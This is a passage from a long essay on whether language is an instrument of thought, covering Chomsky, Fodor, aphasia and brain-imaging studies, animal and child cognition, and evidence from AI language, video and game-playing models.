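| Carruthers | Thoughts that join separate systems | Necessary | In adults too | Sentences of a natural language |
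| Vygotsky | Planning and self-control | Transforms it | From childhood on | Conversation turned inwards |
| Whorf | Habitual thought | Shapes it | Once learned | One particular language |
| Dennett | Most of what is special to human minds | Transforms it | Once learned | Words, used as tools |

### Fodor's language of thought

Jerry Fodor also thought that people think in a language, but not one that anybody speaks. His language of thought, or "mentalese", is an innate code with its own symbols and rules for combining them. In his view, someone who believes that there are cats has a mental sentence with that content, whether they speak English, Korean or no language at all.

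One of Fodor's arguments concerns how children learn words. To learn "cat", a child has to work out something like "people use 'cat' for cats", so the child must already be able to represent cats. If this required English, nobody could begin to learn English. Fodor concluded that learning English is learning which sentences go with which thoughts. The argument implies that people are born with most of their basic concepts, an awkward consequence that he accepted. Someone who rejects that consequence can still agree that a child needs some way of thinking before learning a first language.

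Chomsky uses Fodor's phrase in a different sense when he says that the language faculty itself provides a kind of language of thought, "quite possibly the only" one. Fodor holds that the faculty takes a thought and finds a sentence for it, whereas Chomsky holds that it builds the thought, which externalisation then turns into speech or sign.

### Expressing thoughts and constituting them

In *Language as an instrument of thought*, Asoulin distinguishes two claims. The weak one is that people use language primarily to express thoughts. The strong one is that language gives some thoughts their structure, so that a creature without language couldn't have them. Asoulin defends the strong claim, but he agrees that animals think, that speakers of different languages can think the same things, and that English is not the medium of thought. By "language" he means the mechanisms underlying every language,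 which build phrases out of smaller phrases.

He illustrates the claim with a thought experiment by the linguist Tanya Reinhart, in which a primate acquires all human concepts, a human system of logic and the ability to code information in sounds, but no language faculty. Reinhart argued that the primate still couldn't reason as people do, because logic works on whole propositions and the primate would have no way to build propositions from its concepts.

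This shows that the primate needs some way of combining concepts, but not that it needs language. Fodor would say that it combines them in mentalese. Asoulin himself says that the underlying mechanisms are not linguistic, since otherwise they could not explain language. If so, the strong claim amounts to little more than the idea that structured thought requires a capacity to build structures, which Fodor never denied. The claim is substantive if it means that the same capacity builds both thoughts and sentences, and researchers can investigate whether that is true.

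In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, Watumull (2024) denies that there is a useful distinction between having a thought and expressing it. He cites the experience of finding out what one thinks by saying it. People also have the opposite experience of knowing what they mean but being unable to find the words. Watumull answers that finding the words may be difficult but is never impossible. Even if he is right, being able to put a thought into words eventually doesn't show that the words created it.

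He also complains that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language", "thought" or "communication". They do say that by "language" they mean the representations and computations people use to produce and understand meaningful sequences of words. That is narrower than a general capacity for combining concepts, so evidence that language in their sense doesn't enable thought may not count against Asoulin's claim.

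### Chomsky's four arguments

Chomsky offers several reasons for thinking that language is an instrument of thought:

1. People use language mostly inside their heads.
2. The rules that determine meaning ignore the order of words, which matters only for speech or sign.
3. Where ease of computation conflicts with ease of communication, computation wins.
4. Sentences are often ambiguous, which would be a flaw in a system for communicating.

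He concludes that externalisation is secondary, and that communication is even more so because it is only one use of externalised language. None of these premises entails the conclusion, but each is supposed to make it more likely.

#### Talking to oneself

Chomsky's evidence for the first premise is mostly introspection, which he qualifies with "at least mine". Other people's introspection may differ. Fernyhough and Borghi, in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, write only that "many people" report inner speech.

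Inner speech may be a form of communication. Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, argues that people who talk to themselves use devices that their language developed for talking to others. Conversation creates commitments as well as conveying information, so self-talk can serve a purpose even when it tells the speaker nothing new. Someone who thinks "I'll call her tomorrow", for example, has made a commitment. Bainbridge, Bryant and Dale, in *Reconsidering intrapersonal communication through an interdisciplinary lens*, likewise treat self-talk and imagined conversations as cases in which one person is both sender and receiver. On either account, one would expect a species that talks a great deal to have a lot of inner speech.

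A more serious difficulty is that the sentences people notice in their heads are in a language such as English or Korean, with words in a definite order and usually a sound. Chomsky holds that order and sound belong to externalisation, so inner speech is already partly externalised and cannot be the unordered structure that he thinks constitutes thought. He can reply that thinking is mostly unconscious and that only fragments of it reach awareness. He may be right, but then introspection gives no reason to believe that the unconscious part is language.

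Even an accurate count of uses wouldn't settle what language is for. Chomsky points out that the spine holds people up, protects nerves, makes blood cells and stores calcium, and that it is unclear which of these is its function. Asoulin thinks something has a function only relative to a theory. The heart's function is to pump blood in a theory of circulation, but in a theory of diagnosis, its thumping may matter. He allows that communication might be the function of language in evolutionary theory, while thought is its function in linguistics. If so, much of the disagreement over the "primary" function disappears.

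#### Word order

For the second premise, Chomsky uses the sentence "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim." It says that the eagles swim instinctively, although "fly" is closer to the adverb. Asoulin adds examples with pronouns:

- In John's picture of Mary, she found a scratch.
- In John's picture of Mary, she looks sick.

In the first sentence "she" has to refer to someone other than Mary, but in the second it can refer to Mary. "Mary" comes before "she" in both, so word order can't explain the difference. Linguists explain it by the phrases' positions in the sentence structure.

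Chomsky (2016), in *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language*, infers that the mind builds meanings without any order and adds order only because people can't say several words at once. The premise is fairly convincing for examples like these, but the inference to thought is not. Listeners must work out who did what to whom, so a system for communicating complicated thoughts would also need rules that refer to structure. Even if the mind adds order last, that doesn't explain why it builds the sentence.

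Asoulin also cites evidence that children acquire sign languages in much the same way as spoken ones, so the core of language doesn't depend on sound. Fedorenko and colleagues agree. They report that the language network responds to speech, writing and sign alike, and they describe its representations as abstract. But they still think the network serves communication, because an abstract system can connect thoughts with signals of any kind.

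#### Computation against communication

Chomsky's usual example for the third premise is the silent copy that Merge leaves behind when it moves a phrase. Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, gives a pair of questions that show the cost to listeners:

- What did John say that Mary wanted?
- What did John say that offended Mary?

In the first question, "what" stands for the thing Mary wanted, so its silent copy comes after "wanted". In the second, it stands for the thing John said, so the copy comes after "say". A listener who has heard only "What did John say that" can't tell which kind of question is coming. If speakers pronounced the second copy too, or replaced it with "it", the listener wouldn't have to guess. Chomsky explains the silence by saying that the system computes and articulates as little as possible.

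But pronouncing less benefits the speaker, and a good communication system has to suit speakers as well as listeners. So the silent copy is just as easy to explain on the view Chomsky opposes.

He has a better example. Start with "They asked if the mechanics fixed the cars", and ask about the number of cars or of mechanics:

- Good: How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?
- Bad: How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?

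The ban saves no one any effort here. The speaker has to find a longer way to ask the second question, so the ban seems to make communication harder. Chomsky acknowledges that Italian seems to allow such questions, and thinks this has to do with how Italian treats subjects.

He also calls the forbidden question "a fine thought". That is a strange description if the language faculty generates thoughts, because whatever blocks the sentence should block the thought too. A defender could say that the thought has the structure of the longer, permitted version. But then the example would show only that speakers can't pronounce one arrangement, and it would be little evidence about how well language suits thinking.

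Chomsky says that computation wins "in every known case", but he gives examples rather than a survey. Fedorenko and colleagues cite studies in which communication seems to have shaped language. For example, a language can have a few vague words for relatives or many precise ones, but most real systems are about as simple as they could be without conveying less. Languages also tend to have short words for common things and to keep related words close together. Chomsky could assign most of this to externalisation, and the two sides are largely describing different parts of language.

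#### Ambiguity

In 2002 Chomsky said that language is badly designed if the aim is never to misunderstand one another, because it contains ambiguity. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that he has this backwards. Their argument uses entropy, which is the average surprisal of the intended meaning:

$$H(M) = -\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m)$$

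Take the word "run", which can mean a point in baseball or a tear in a pair of tights. Suppose, with invented figures, that people mean each of these half the time. Out of context, the entropy is 1 bit. But people mostly talk about runs in baseball when the subject is baseball, and about runs in tights when the subject is clothes. If the context makes the right meaning 99% likely, the remaining entropy is

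$$-(0.99\log_2 0.99 + 0.01\log_2 0.01) \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Two separate words would use a whole bit to convey something the listener already almost knows. An efficient code leaves out what the context supplies, so its words look ambiguous in isolation. Using the same word for both meanings also lets speakers reuse one that is short and easy to say. Piantadosi and colleagues predicted that easy words would have more meanings, and found that shorter and more frequent words do in English, German and Dutch.

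Svenonius objects that this covers the wrong kind of ambiguity. "Everybody didn't like the movie" can mean that nobody liked it or that some people didn't. "Not everybody liked the movie" is just as short and has only one of these meanings, so the ambiguity saves the speaker no effort. He also doubts the argument about words. English speakers could have changed the French *banque* to "bonk" or "pank" when they borrowed it, and kept it distinct from the bank of a river without making it longer. The mathematics shows that ambiguity is compatible with good design, but not that every ambiguity in English is useful, and the ones that arise from sentence structure are still a puzzle.

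The statistics about words are weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Miller's monkey updated*, Caplan, Kodner and Yang wrote a program that strings together typical sound sequences and assigns them meanings at random. The program has no speaker, listener or context, but its short, easy words still ended up with more meanings, because a random process produces them more often. By these measures, its vocabulary was even more efficient than real English.

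In *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, Trott and Bergen (2022) used a similar baseline to look for effects beyond chance. Among words of each length, they distributed meanings according to how typical each word's sounds were of the language, then compared the result with the real vocabulary. In six languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, frequent words had fewer unrelated meanings than the baseline predicted. Languages seem to limit ambiguity where listeners would encounter it most often. This is good evidence that communication has affected vocabularies, though the effect is nearly the opposite of the one Piantadosi and colleagues proposed.

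Fedorenko and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from ambiguity. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so an instrument of thought shouldn't be ambiguous either. Svenonius answers that the thinker has one definite structure in mind, and the ambiguity appears only when externalisation gives two structures the same words. On this account, the unordered structures could still be thoughts. But the English sentence in someone's head is not the thought, since the sentence is ambiguous and the thought isn't. Chomsky's first argument relied on such sentences to show that people use language mainly to think.

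### Universal grammar without the claim about thought

None of this bears much on UG. Pinker thinks the language faculty is innate and evolved for communication, and Fodor's mentalese is also compatible with an innate language faculty. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that the language network corresponds to the "abstract computational system" that Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch called the narrow faculty of language, though they deny that any kind of thinking tested so far requires that network.

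Chomsky's claim about thought follows from UG only if people reason with the structures the language faculty builds and no other system in the mind could do the same job. His account of evolution assumes both. The first person with Merge, he writes, was "uniquely capable of thought", including planning and inference. Researchers can test planning and inference in animals and in people who can no longer use language. If these people reason well, a defender of Chomsky has to say that they still have Merge and have lost only the means of connecting it to words. Asoulin takes roughly this view of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It predicts that patients who can neither produce nor understand sentences combine ideas using a system with the same structure as the syntax they seem to have lost.

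## Evidence from people and animals on thinking without language

If people think with the structures that their language faculty builds, someone who loses language should also lose some of the ability to think. Fedorenko and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that this doesn't happen. They claim that no kind of thinking that researchers have tested requires language, and that a good command of language doesn't guarantee the ability to think. The first claim matters more for Chomsky, who holds that language is necessary for characteristically human thought but doesn't hold that it is sufficient.

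### How researchers find the language network

Brain scans can test the first claim only if researchers know which parts of the brain handle language. Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT finds them with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. People in the scanner read sentences, then lists of invented words like "blunker" and "stowlaf". Both involve recognising letters, but only the sentences have syntax and ordinary meaning. The areas of the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond more to the sentences are that person's language network. The same areas are active when people speak or write.

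The language network's position varies from person to person, and areas for general problem-solving lie right beside it, so researchers locate it separately in each person. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly one region of the left temporal lobe responded to sentences and to a hard memory task. The difference was 1.39 when they used the same whole region for everyone, and 2.80 when they used only the tenth of it that responded most to language in each person. Studies that average brains together can therefore make language and reasoning seem to overlap when they don't overlap in anyone.

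Researchers can also find the language network without a language task. *Situating the left-lateralized language network* identified it in all seven people tested, based on which brain areas' activity rises and falls together.

Once they have located the network, researchers measure its activity while the person does something else. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it hardly responds to arithmetic, memory tasks, computer code or thinking about other people's beliefs. The same spots respond strongly to sentences, so the scanner can detect their activity, though it could still miss a brief burst. Scans of healthy people show at most that they don't use the network for a task. To learn whether people could do the task without it, researchers have to study patients whose network is damaged.

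### The 2026 study of logic

Kean, Fung and colleagues, including Fedorenko and the aphasia researcher Rosemary Varley, combined the two methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (*PNAS*, July 2026). They chose logic because philosophers have often thought that it depends on language.

The two patients, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (50), had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes, and both had lost most of their language in their forties. Neither could reliably work out who did what in "The diver splashed the dolphin", where the meanings of the words alone don't settle it. They scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar.

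In the rule-induction task, each patient saw a list of numbers and a second list made from it by a hidden rule. For example, "5, 7" became "7, 5, 7". The patient then wrote down what the rule would do to a new list, learned whether the answer was right, and tried another. Testing on a rule stopped after four correct answers in a row. Some rules used arithmetic, such as adding 2 to every number, and others removed repeated numbers or rotated the list.

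S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Forty people of similar age without brain damage tried ten rules each, and neither patient differed significantly from them. (G.S. could also draw diagrams of some rules. Michalowski (2026), in *Separating logic and language*, adds that the patients could convey rules with gestures.)

The second task is important because comparing one patient with a control group can easily miss a moderate impairment. Each problem showed a grid of geometric patterns with one missing, and the patient chose the pattern that completed it. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. These scores were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 1% and 4% of people their age would score that high.

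The researchers also scanned 29 healthy adults, of whom 17 did the rule and pattern tasks and 23 judged syllogisms. In an easy syllogism, the first premise is that the block isn't yellow if it's large, the second is that it's large, and the conclusion is that it isn't yellow. In a hard one, the second premise is that the block is yellow, and the conclusion is that it isn't large. The table shows how much more the language network responded to the first condition in each pair:

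| Comparison | Extra response (% signal change) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and invented words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule and applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard and easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule did have a statistically significant effect, so the abstract's statement that the network "is not engaged" is a little too strong. But the effect was only about a sixth as large as that of language, and the network responded less to finding rules than to reading invented words.

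The syllogism result is harder to interpret. The network responded strongly to both easy and hard syllogisms, as expected when people read sentences. If it also did the same amount of deduction for both kinds, comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The patients couldn't take this test because it was verbal, and the pattern task mixes deduction with guessing at rules. The evidence that people can think without language is therefore stronger for finding rules than for pure deduction.

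The reasoning engaged other parts of the brain. Finding rules and solving patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many difficult tasks. Hard syllogisms engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas.

Two patients are enough to refute the claim that everyone needs working language to find such rules. But several studies of larger groups, including work by Juliana Baldo and colleagues, found that patients with worse aphasia also tend to reason worse. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke that damages language areas often damages neighbouring areas too. This is a good reply, because a shared injury can explain why language and reasoning usually fail together. The theory that reasoning requires language can't easily explain patients who lose language but can still reason.

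### Earlier patients, infants and animals

In 2005 Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia on arithmetic. The men had trouble telling "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and they could do sums with brackets. Like sentences, arithmetic expressions have parts within parts whose order matters, so the men had kept the ability to handle such structure in arithmetic after losing it for sentences. In 2006 Ian Apperly and colleagues reported on a patient with severely impaired grammar who could still work out what someone falsely believed, and even what one person believed about another's belief.

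All these patients had used language for decades before losing it, so language may have built their ability to reason, which then no longer needed it. Kean and colleagues say their study doesn't address this possibility. Infants and animals provide better evidence on this question, although they can't do anything as complicated as the patients' tasks.

In 2018 Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops. A cup scooped up one of them behind a screen, leaving only its top visible. When the other object came out from behind the screen, an infant could infer which one was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, as if they had worked out by elimination what should be in it.

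But Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey had found in 2016 that children of two and a half failed a test with similar logic. The experimenter hid one sticker in each of two pairs of cups, then showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair had to contain a sticker. Three-year-olds reliably chose it, but the younger children didn't. Language may have helped the older children, or they may just have been better at keeping four cups in mind.

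Scrub jays seem to plan. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues kept jays overnight in one of two compartments, only one of which provided breakfast. When the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds food to store one evening, they put about three times as much in the compartment without breakfast as in the other. They hadn't been able to store food there before, so they couldn't have learned to do this from the results. They also weren't hungry when they stored the food, which is evidence against the explanation that they had simply associated the place with hunger. The experiment counts against Chomsky's suggestion that planning began with Merge, unless he means a kind of planning that the jays don't show.

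### Good language and poor reasoning

Fedorenko and colleagues support their second claim by citing conditions such as Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, in which they say people may have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can also disrupt reasoning but leave grammar intact. Christopher, the man who learned Berber but did poorly on reasoning tests, is a similar case.

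These cases refute the claim that a mind with syntax automatically reasons well. They are only weak evidence against Chomsky's view, because he can say that reasoning requires memory and attention as well as syntax.

### Finding a corner in a room

Carruthers's main evidence that sentences join information from separate mental systems comes from experiments on how people reorient themselves. In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999), Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room, then turned participants round until they were disoriented. If all the walls are white, diagonally opposite corners look the same, so even people who remember the room's shape perfectly can do no better than 50%. If one wall is blue, they can pick the right corner every time by combining the colour with the shape.

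In one experiment, adults saw an object hidden in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, and were then turned around until they lost their bearings. The room's shape narrowed the search to two opposite corners, and the blue wall showed which was correct. Adults normally use both clues. Rats and young children in similar experiments used only the shape and divided their searches between the two corners. Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues found that adults did the same while repeating a stream of speech as they heard it, but adults who copied a rhythm by clapping could still use the blue wall. This suggested that people need language to think something like "left of the blue wall".

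The result has not held up well. Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the first experiment in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, and in 2008 they reported that the effect disappeared when participants had clear instructions or a larger room. A spatial task interfered at least as much as repeating speech. *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation* similarly found disruption only when the instructions were unclear and the participants had distracting visual information. It made no difference whether people repeated meaningful prose or nonsense syllables, which suggests grammar wasn't involved. People with severe aphasia can also still combine the two cues.

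Rats aren't typical of other animals either. Fish, chicks and monkeys have all used a coloured wall together with a room's shape. *Two Fields Are Better Than One*, by Twyman, Nardi and Newcombe, discusses this pattern in comparing species. *The spatial reorientation data do not support the thesis*, a reply to Carruthers, argues that these experiments give no reason to think that language joins the systems.

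Language does help children with the task. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) found that four-year-olds used a red wall much more often if the experimenter had said "I'm hiding the sticker at the red wall." Saying "The red wall can help you get the sticker" also worked, but "Look at this pretty red wall" didn't. The children could learn from the sentence about help that the wall was worth using, but it didn't include the sticker's location, so it can't have supplied the thought that joins colour and place.

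Some studies of verbal interference have better controls. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* describes an experiment on Russian speakers, whose language has separate basic words for light and dark blue. They were better at distinguishing two shades when the shades had different names, and this advantage disappeared during a verbal task but not during a non-verbal one. Language apparently affected how they compared colours at that moment, but an advantage in distinguishing some shades doesn't show that people need language to think about colour.

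Kean and colleagues add that repeating words or syllables mainly occupies brain areas for hearing and articulating speech, which are separate from the language network. If so, interference from such tasks shows little about whether people think with syntax.

### Exact numbers

The evidence that language enables thought is stronger for exact numbers. Pirahã has no words for exact quantities, according to fieldwork by Everett and others. In 2008 Michael Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson laid out up to ten spools of thread and asked 14 Pirahã adults to lay out the same number of balloons. The adults matched the number almost perfectly when they could see the spools. When the researchers hid the spools after showing them, or dropped objects one at a time into a can, the adults made more mistakes as the numbers grew. They seemed to understand that two sets could match exactly, but couldn't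 keep the exact number in mind.

In 2004, Peter Gordon found errors even on the simplest matching tasks. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora also found such errors in 2012, and suggested that the villagers in the 2008 study did better because Madora had taught some of them invented number words.

Pirahã culture differs from industrial ones in many other ways, so the lack of number words may not explain the Pirahã results. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues addressed this in 2011 by testing deaf adults in Nicaragua who used home sign. These adults lived among people who count, and they used money. They often held up fingers to show how many things there were, but the number of fingers was only approximately right for more than three things. They also made mistakes when matching sets of more than three. They had neither number words nor schooling in arithmetic, but living in a culture that uses exact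 numbers was not enough for them to match larger sets reliably.

People who know number words seem to use them to remember quantities. Frank, Fedorenko and others reported in 2012 that English speakers made errors like the Pirahã adults' while doing a verbal task. A non-verbal task, matched in difficulty for each participant, did not have this effect. The experiment therefore has the control that Kean and colleagues say many interference studies lack. In *Language and number* (2001), Spelke and Tsivkin taught bilingual students new arithmetic in either Russian or English. The students later retrieved exact answers better in the language they had learned them in, but retrieved approximate answers equally well in both.

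Varley's patients could read and write digits, which would explain how they did arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that a symbol such as "9" serves the same purpose as the word "nine" without using the language network. Together, the studies suggest that people need a learned set of symbols to keep track of exact numbers above three or four, but that the symbols needn't be words. This supports a weak form of the language-for-thought hypothesis, since children usually get their first such symbols by learning to count aloud. It doesn't support Chomsky's version, because Pirahã speakers have syntax and still have trouble with exact numbers.

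### Understanding what other people believe

In a standard test of false-belief understanding, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, and somebody else moves it to a basket. The child must say where the first person will look for it. Most hearing children answer correctly by about five, but deaf children of hearing parents often do so much later. Many of these deaf children get little accessible language in their early years, so they provide evidence about development that studies of aphasia can't.

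In a 2007 study, Brenda Schick, Peter and Jill de Villiers and Robert Hoffmeister tested 176 deaf children aged three to eight. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed, even on versions of the test that needed very little language. Deafness didn't cause the delay, because those with deaf parents, who had seen sign language from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age. Scores also depended on vocabulary and on how well children understood sentences like "He thinks the toy is in the box", which can be true even if the toy isn't in the box.

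Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found the same problem in adults in 2009. They gave the first two cohorts of Nicaraguan signers a picture test that used few words. Adults from the first cohort, who had learned the language when it was new, used few signs for thinking or knowing and mostly failed the test. The adolescents from the second cohort did better. Two years later, some of the adults had learned more of these signs and their scores had improved. The adults had far more experience of life than the adolescents, so social experience without the right language does not seem to be enough. But the study included fewer than twenty signers, and the adults' improvement could also have come from two more years of conversation with younger people.

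Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language deprivation harms children, and attribute the harm to missing information. A child who can't follow conversations misses most of what people say about their own thoughts. The rival explanation is that sentences with "thinks" give children a format for representing false beliefs. These explanations are hard to separate, because a child who doesn't understand such sentences also misses the information in them. Apperly's patient could reason about beliefs after losing most grammatical ability, so at least adults don't need a working grammar to represent beliefs.

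Fedorenko and colleagues also point out that people who grew up with little language can still learn mathematics, reason about causes and acquire detailed knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. They add that the language network is already separate from other networks in young children. The youngest children in the brain studies they cite were about four, though, and had already been talking for years.

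Symbols seem to help in other areas too. Children do better at comparing sizes across sets of objects if an adult calls the big one "daddy" and the small one "baby", and apes have passed tests of sameness after learning a symbol for "same". The apes didn't need grammar for this. These studies support Dennett's idea of words as tools much more than Chomsky's idea that syntax generates thought.

### Seventeen more regions

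Most of the brain scans measured only the core language areas. Wolna and colleagues examined scans of 772 people and found 17 other regions that respond to both written and spoken language, including parts of the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the middle of the frontal lobes. Fourteen responded more to language than to a hard spatial memory task, the only non-linguistic task the researchers used. Nobody yet knows what these regions contribute.

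They are small. The language areas in the cortex and cerebellum took up about 22 cubic centimetres on average, and only about 3 of those were outside the core areas and their counterparts in the right hemisphere. (Trafton (2026), in *The brain’s language network is more extensive than previously thought*, gives about 5% of the brain's volume for the new regions alone. In the study itself, the whole language system takes up less than 5% of the grey matter.)

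The discovery leaves a gap in the imaging evidence, because Kean and colleagues measured only the five core areas on the left when they tested whether reasoning engages the language network. S.A. and G.S. could have reasoned with language regions that their injuries had spared, although those regions evidently can't replace the core areas in processing syntax, since neither man could work out who splashed whom. Measuring the newly discovered regions in healthy people during the same logic tasks would settle most of the question.

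*Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025) makes the broader criticism that language doesn't belong to a small, fixed set of regions. Wolna and colleagues reply that a region isn't a language region just because it responds to a story. A horror story may engage the amygdala, but so may a frightening picture. Even if language is widely distributed, the patients could still reason despite their impaired grammar.

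### Could Merge be somewhere else?

Chomsky's defenders can reply, much as Asoulin does, that the language network only uses I-language, the grammar inside the speaker's mind, and that Merge happens elsewhere. Watumull argues that tests on patients measure performance, not competence. He compares them to reading tests. Some people know a language perfectly well but can't read it, and no one concludes from this that evolution produced a separate faculty for reading.

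The comparison with people who can't read doesn't help much. We know they have linguistic competence because they can speak and understand speech. S.A. and G.S. had severe trouble producing and understanding grammar in both speech and writing. The only evidence that they still had Merge is that they could reason, but whether reasoning needs Merge is the question under dispute.

Watumull also describes a "Universal Generative Faculty", a set of procedures with no content of their own that build structures in language, music and mathematics. Such a faculty would explain why the patients could still handle brackets in arithmetic. But like Asoulin's underlying mechanisms, it isn't specific to language, so it isn't UG.

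The claim can still be tested if its defenders say what the shared operation should do in the brain. If a single mechanism builds both sentences and logical arguments, some area should become more active as either gets more complex, and damage to it should impair both. Kean and colleagues' results don't support this, because the areas that responded to harder reasoning lay outside the core language network and differed between tasks. A defender could instead say that separate circuits each perform Merge, but testing that would require a way to recognise Merge in a circuit that doesn't process sentences, and nobody has one.

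Watumull writes that no experiment could refute his introspective claim that expressing a thought is the same as creating it. He also denies that language is "for" anything. He thinks it simply exists, like a snowflake or a work of art, and people then find uses for it. If he is right, Fedorenko and colleagues are wrong to call communication its function, but Chomsky can't call thought its function either. Whether people can reason without language doesn't depend on what language is for.

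His best challenge concerns the length of the thoughts tested. He quotes Darwin's one-paragraph summary of natural selection and says that no mind without language could think it. The puzzles that S.A. and G.S. solved take minutes, while Darwin worked on his theory for years, with notes, letters and other people's books. No one has shown that a person with severe aphasia could develop an argument like that. But if such a person failed, it would be hard to tell whether the thinking itself required language or the person just couldn't use notes, letters and books as Darwin did.

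## What language models show about language and thought

Darwin thought that people could no more follow a long train of thought without words than do a long calculation without figures or algebra. Rothschild quotes him in support of an argument that starts from AI:

1. AI systems reason well across many subjects only if they have had extensive training on language.
2. The reason is that language is compact. It records what people care about and leaves out the rest, which makes inference much easier to compute.
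3. Natural language is therefore a powerful medium for thought, and learning one may transform a human mind as well.

Psychologists divide thinking into domains, such as number, location and the goals of other people. Rothschild calls reasoning domain-general if it covers many of these domains and can combine them in one inference. He asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off the edge. The answer didn't cover a roll standing on its end, which would stay where it was. Rothschild contrasts ChatGPT's response with an imaginary system that is fluent but stupid. If asked why American states have different birds as mascots, this system would reply "Birds build nests in many states."

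Rothschild also says that a system with no language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in ways that require reasoning about causes, people and numbers, or learned new games about as fast as people do.

### Video models

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to the video example. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, with no training for the particular task. In one task, it had to animate a red circle moving through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. It succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 78% of small mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about half a year earlier. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than chance on those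 that involved reflection or rotation.

This doesn't refute Rothschild, because Veo 3 has learned to follow written instructions. A language model also rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved their Sudoku. They found that a separate language model couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video model helped solve them.

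The reasoning of video models is also not very dependable. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found Veo 3 weak at abstract logic and long chains of cause and effect. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in newer video models, which produce smooth and consistent motion but often break the rules of the puzzle.

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, is a better test because it learned from video alone. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe how it works:

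1. The program hides part of a video.
2. The network predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part, in the form of a list of numbers, instead of its pixels.
3. The network learns the form of these summaries during training, so nobody tells it which details to keep.

They then showed it pairs of videos. In each pair, one video was physically impossible. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. The model passed if its predictions were further off for the impossible video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 98% of the time on one set of pairs, and 66% and 62% of the time on two others. For collisions, it did no better than an untrained network.

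So a system can learn some physics without language. But these tests cover only one of Rothschild's domains, and he never denied that a system without language can do well in a single domain.

### Learning new games

Rothschild wrote in 2025 that no AI system could pick up a new video game as quickly as a person. That is no longer true. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games without instructions, in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scoring rule for each completed level:

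$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions a good human player needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2$$

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number a human took. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

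*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software, or "harness", for Astra's higher score. But the harness only let Astra use what it had already worked out, as people do when they play.

Astra has had extensive language training, so its success fits Rothschild's claim, but language training was not enough by itself. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and still only 7.78% in July. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI on an earlier set of these games was a language-free network that learned by trial and error, with an efficiency of 12.58%.

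How models kept track of what they had learned greatly affected their scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues had the same model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%.

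Some systems without language learn quickly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that adapts to new problems in a simulated 3D world as fast as people do. But AdA had already practised on a vast number of related problems in that world, and Rothschild's test requires games of many kinds.

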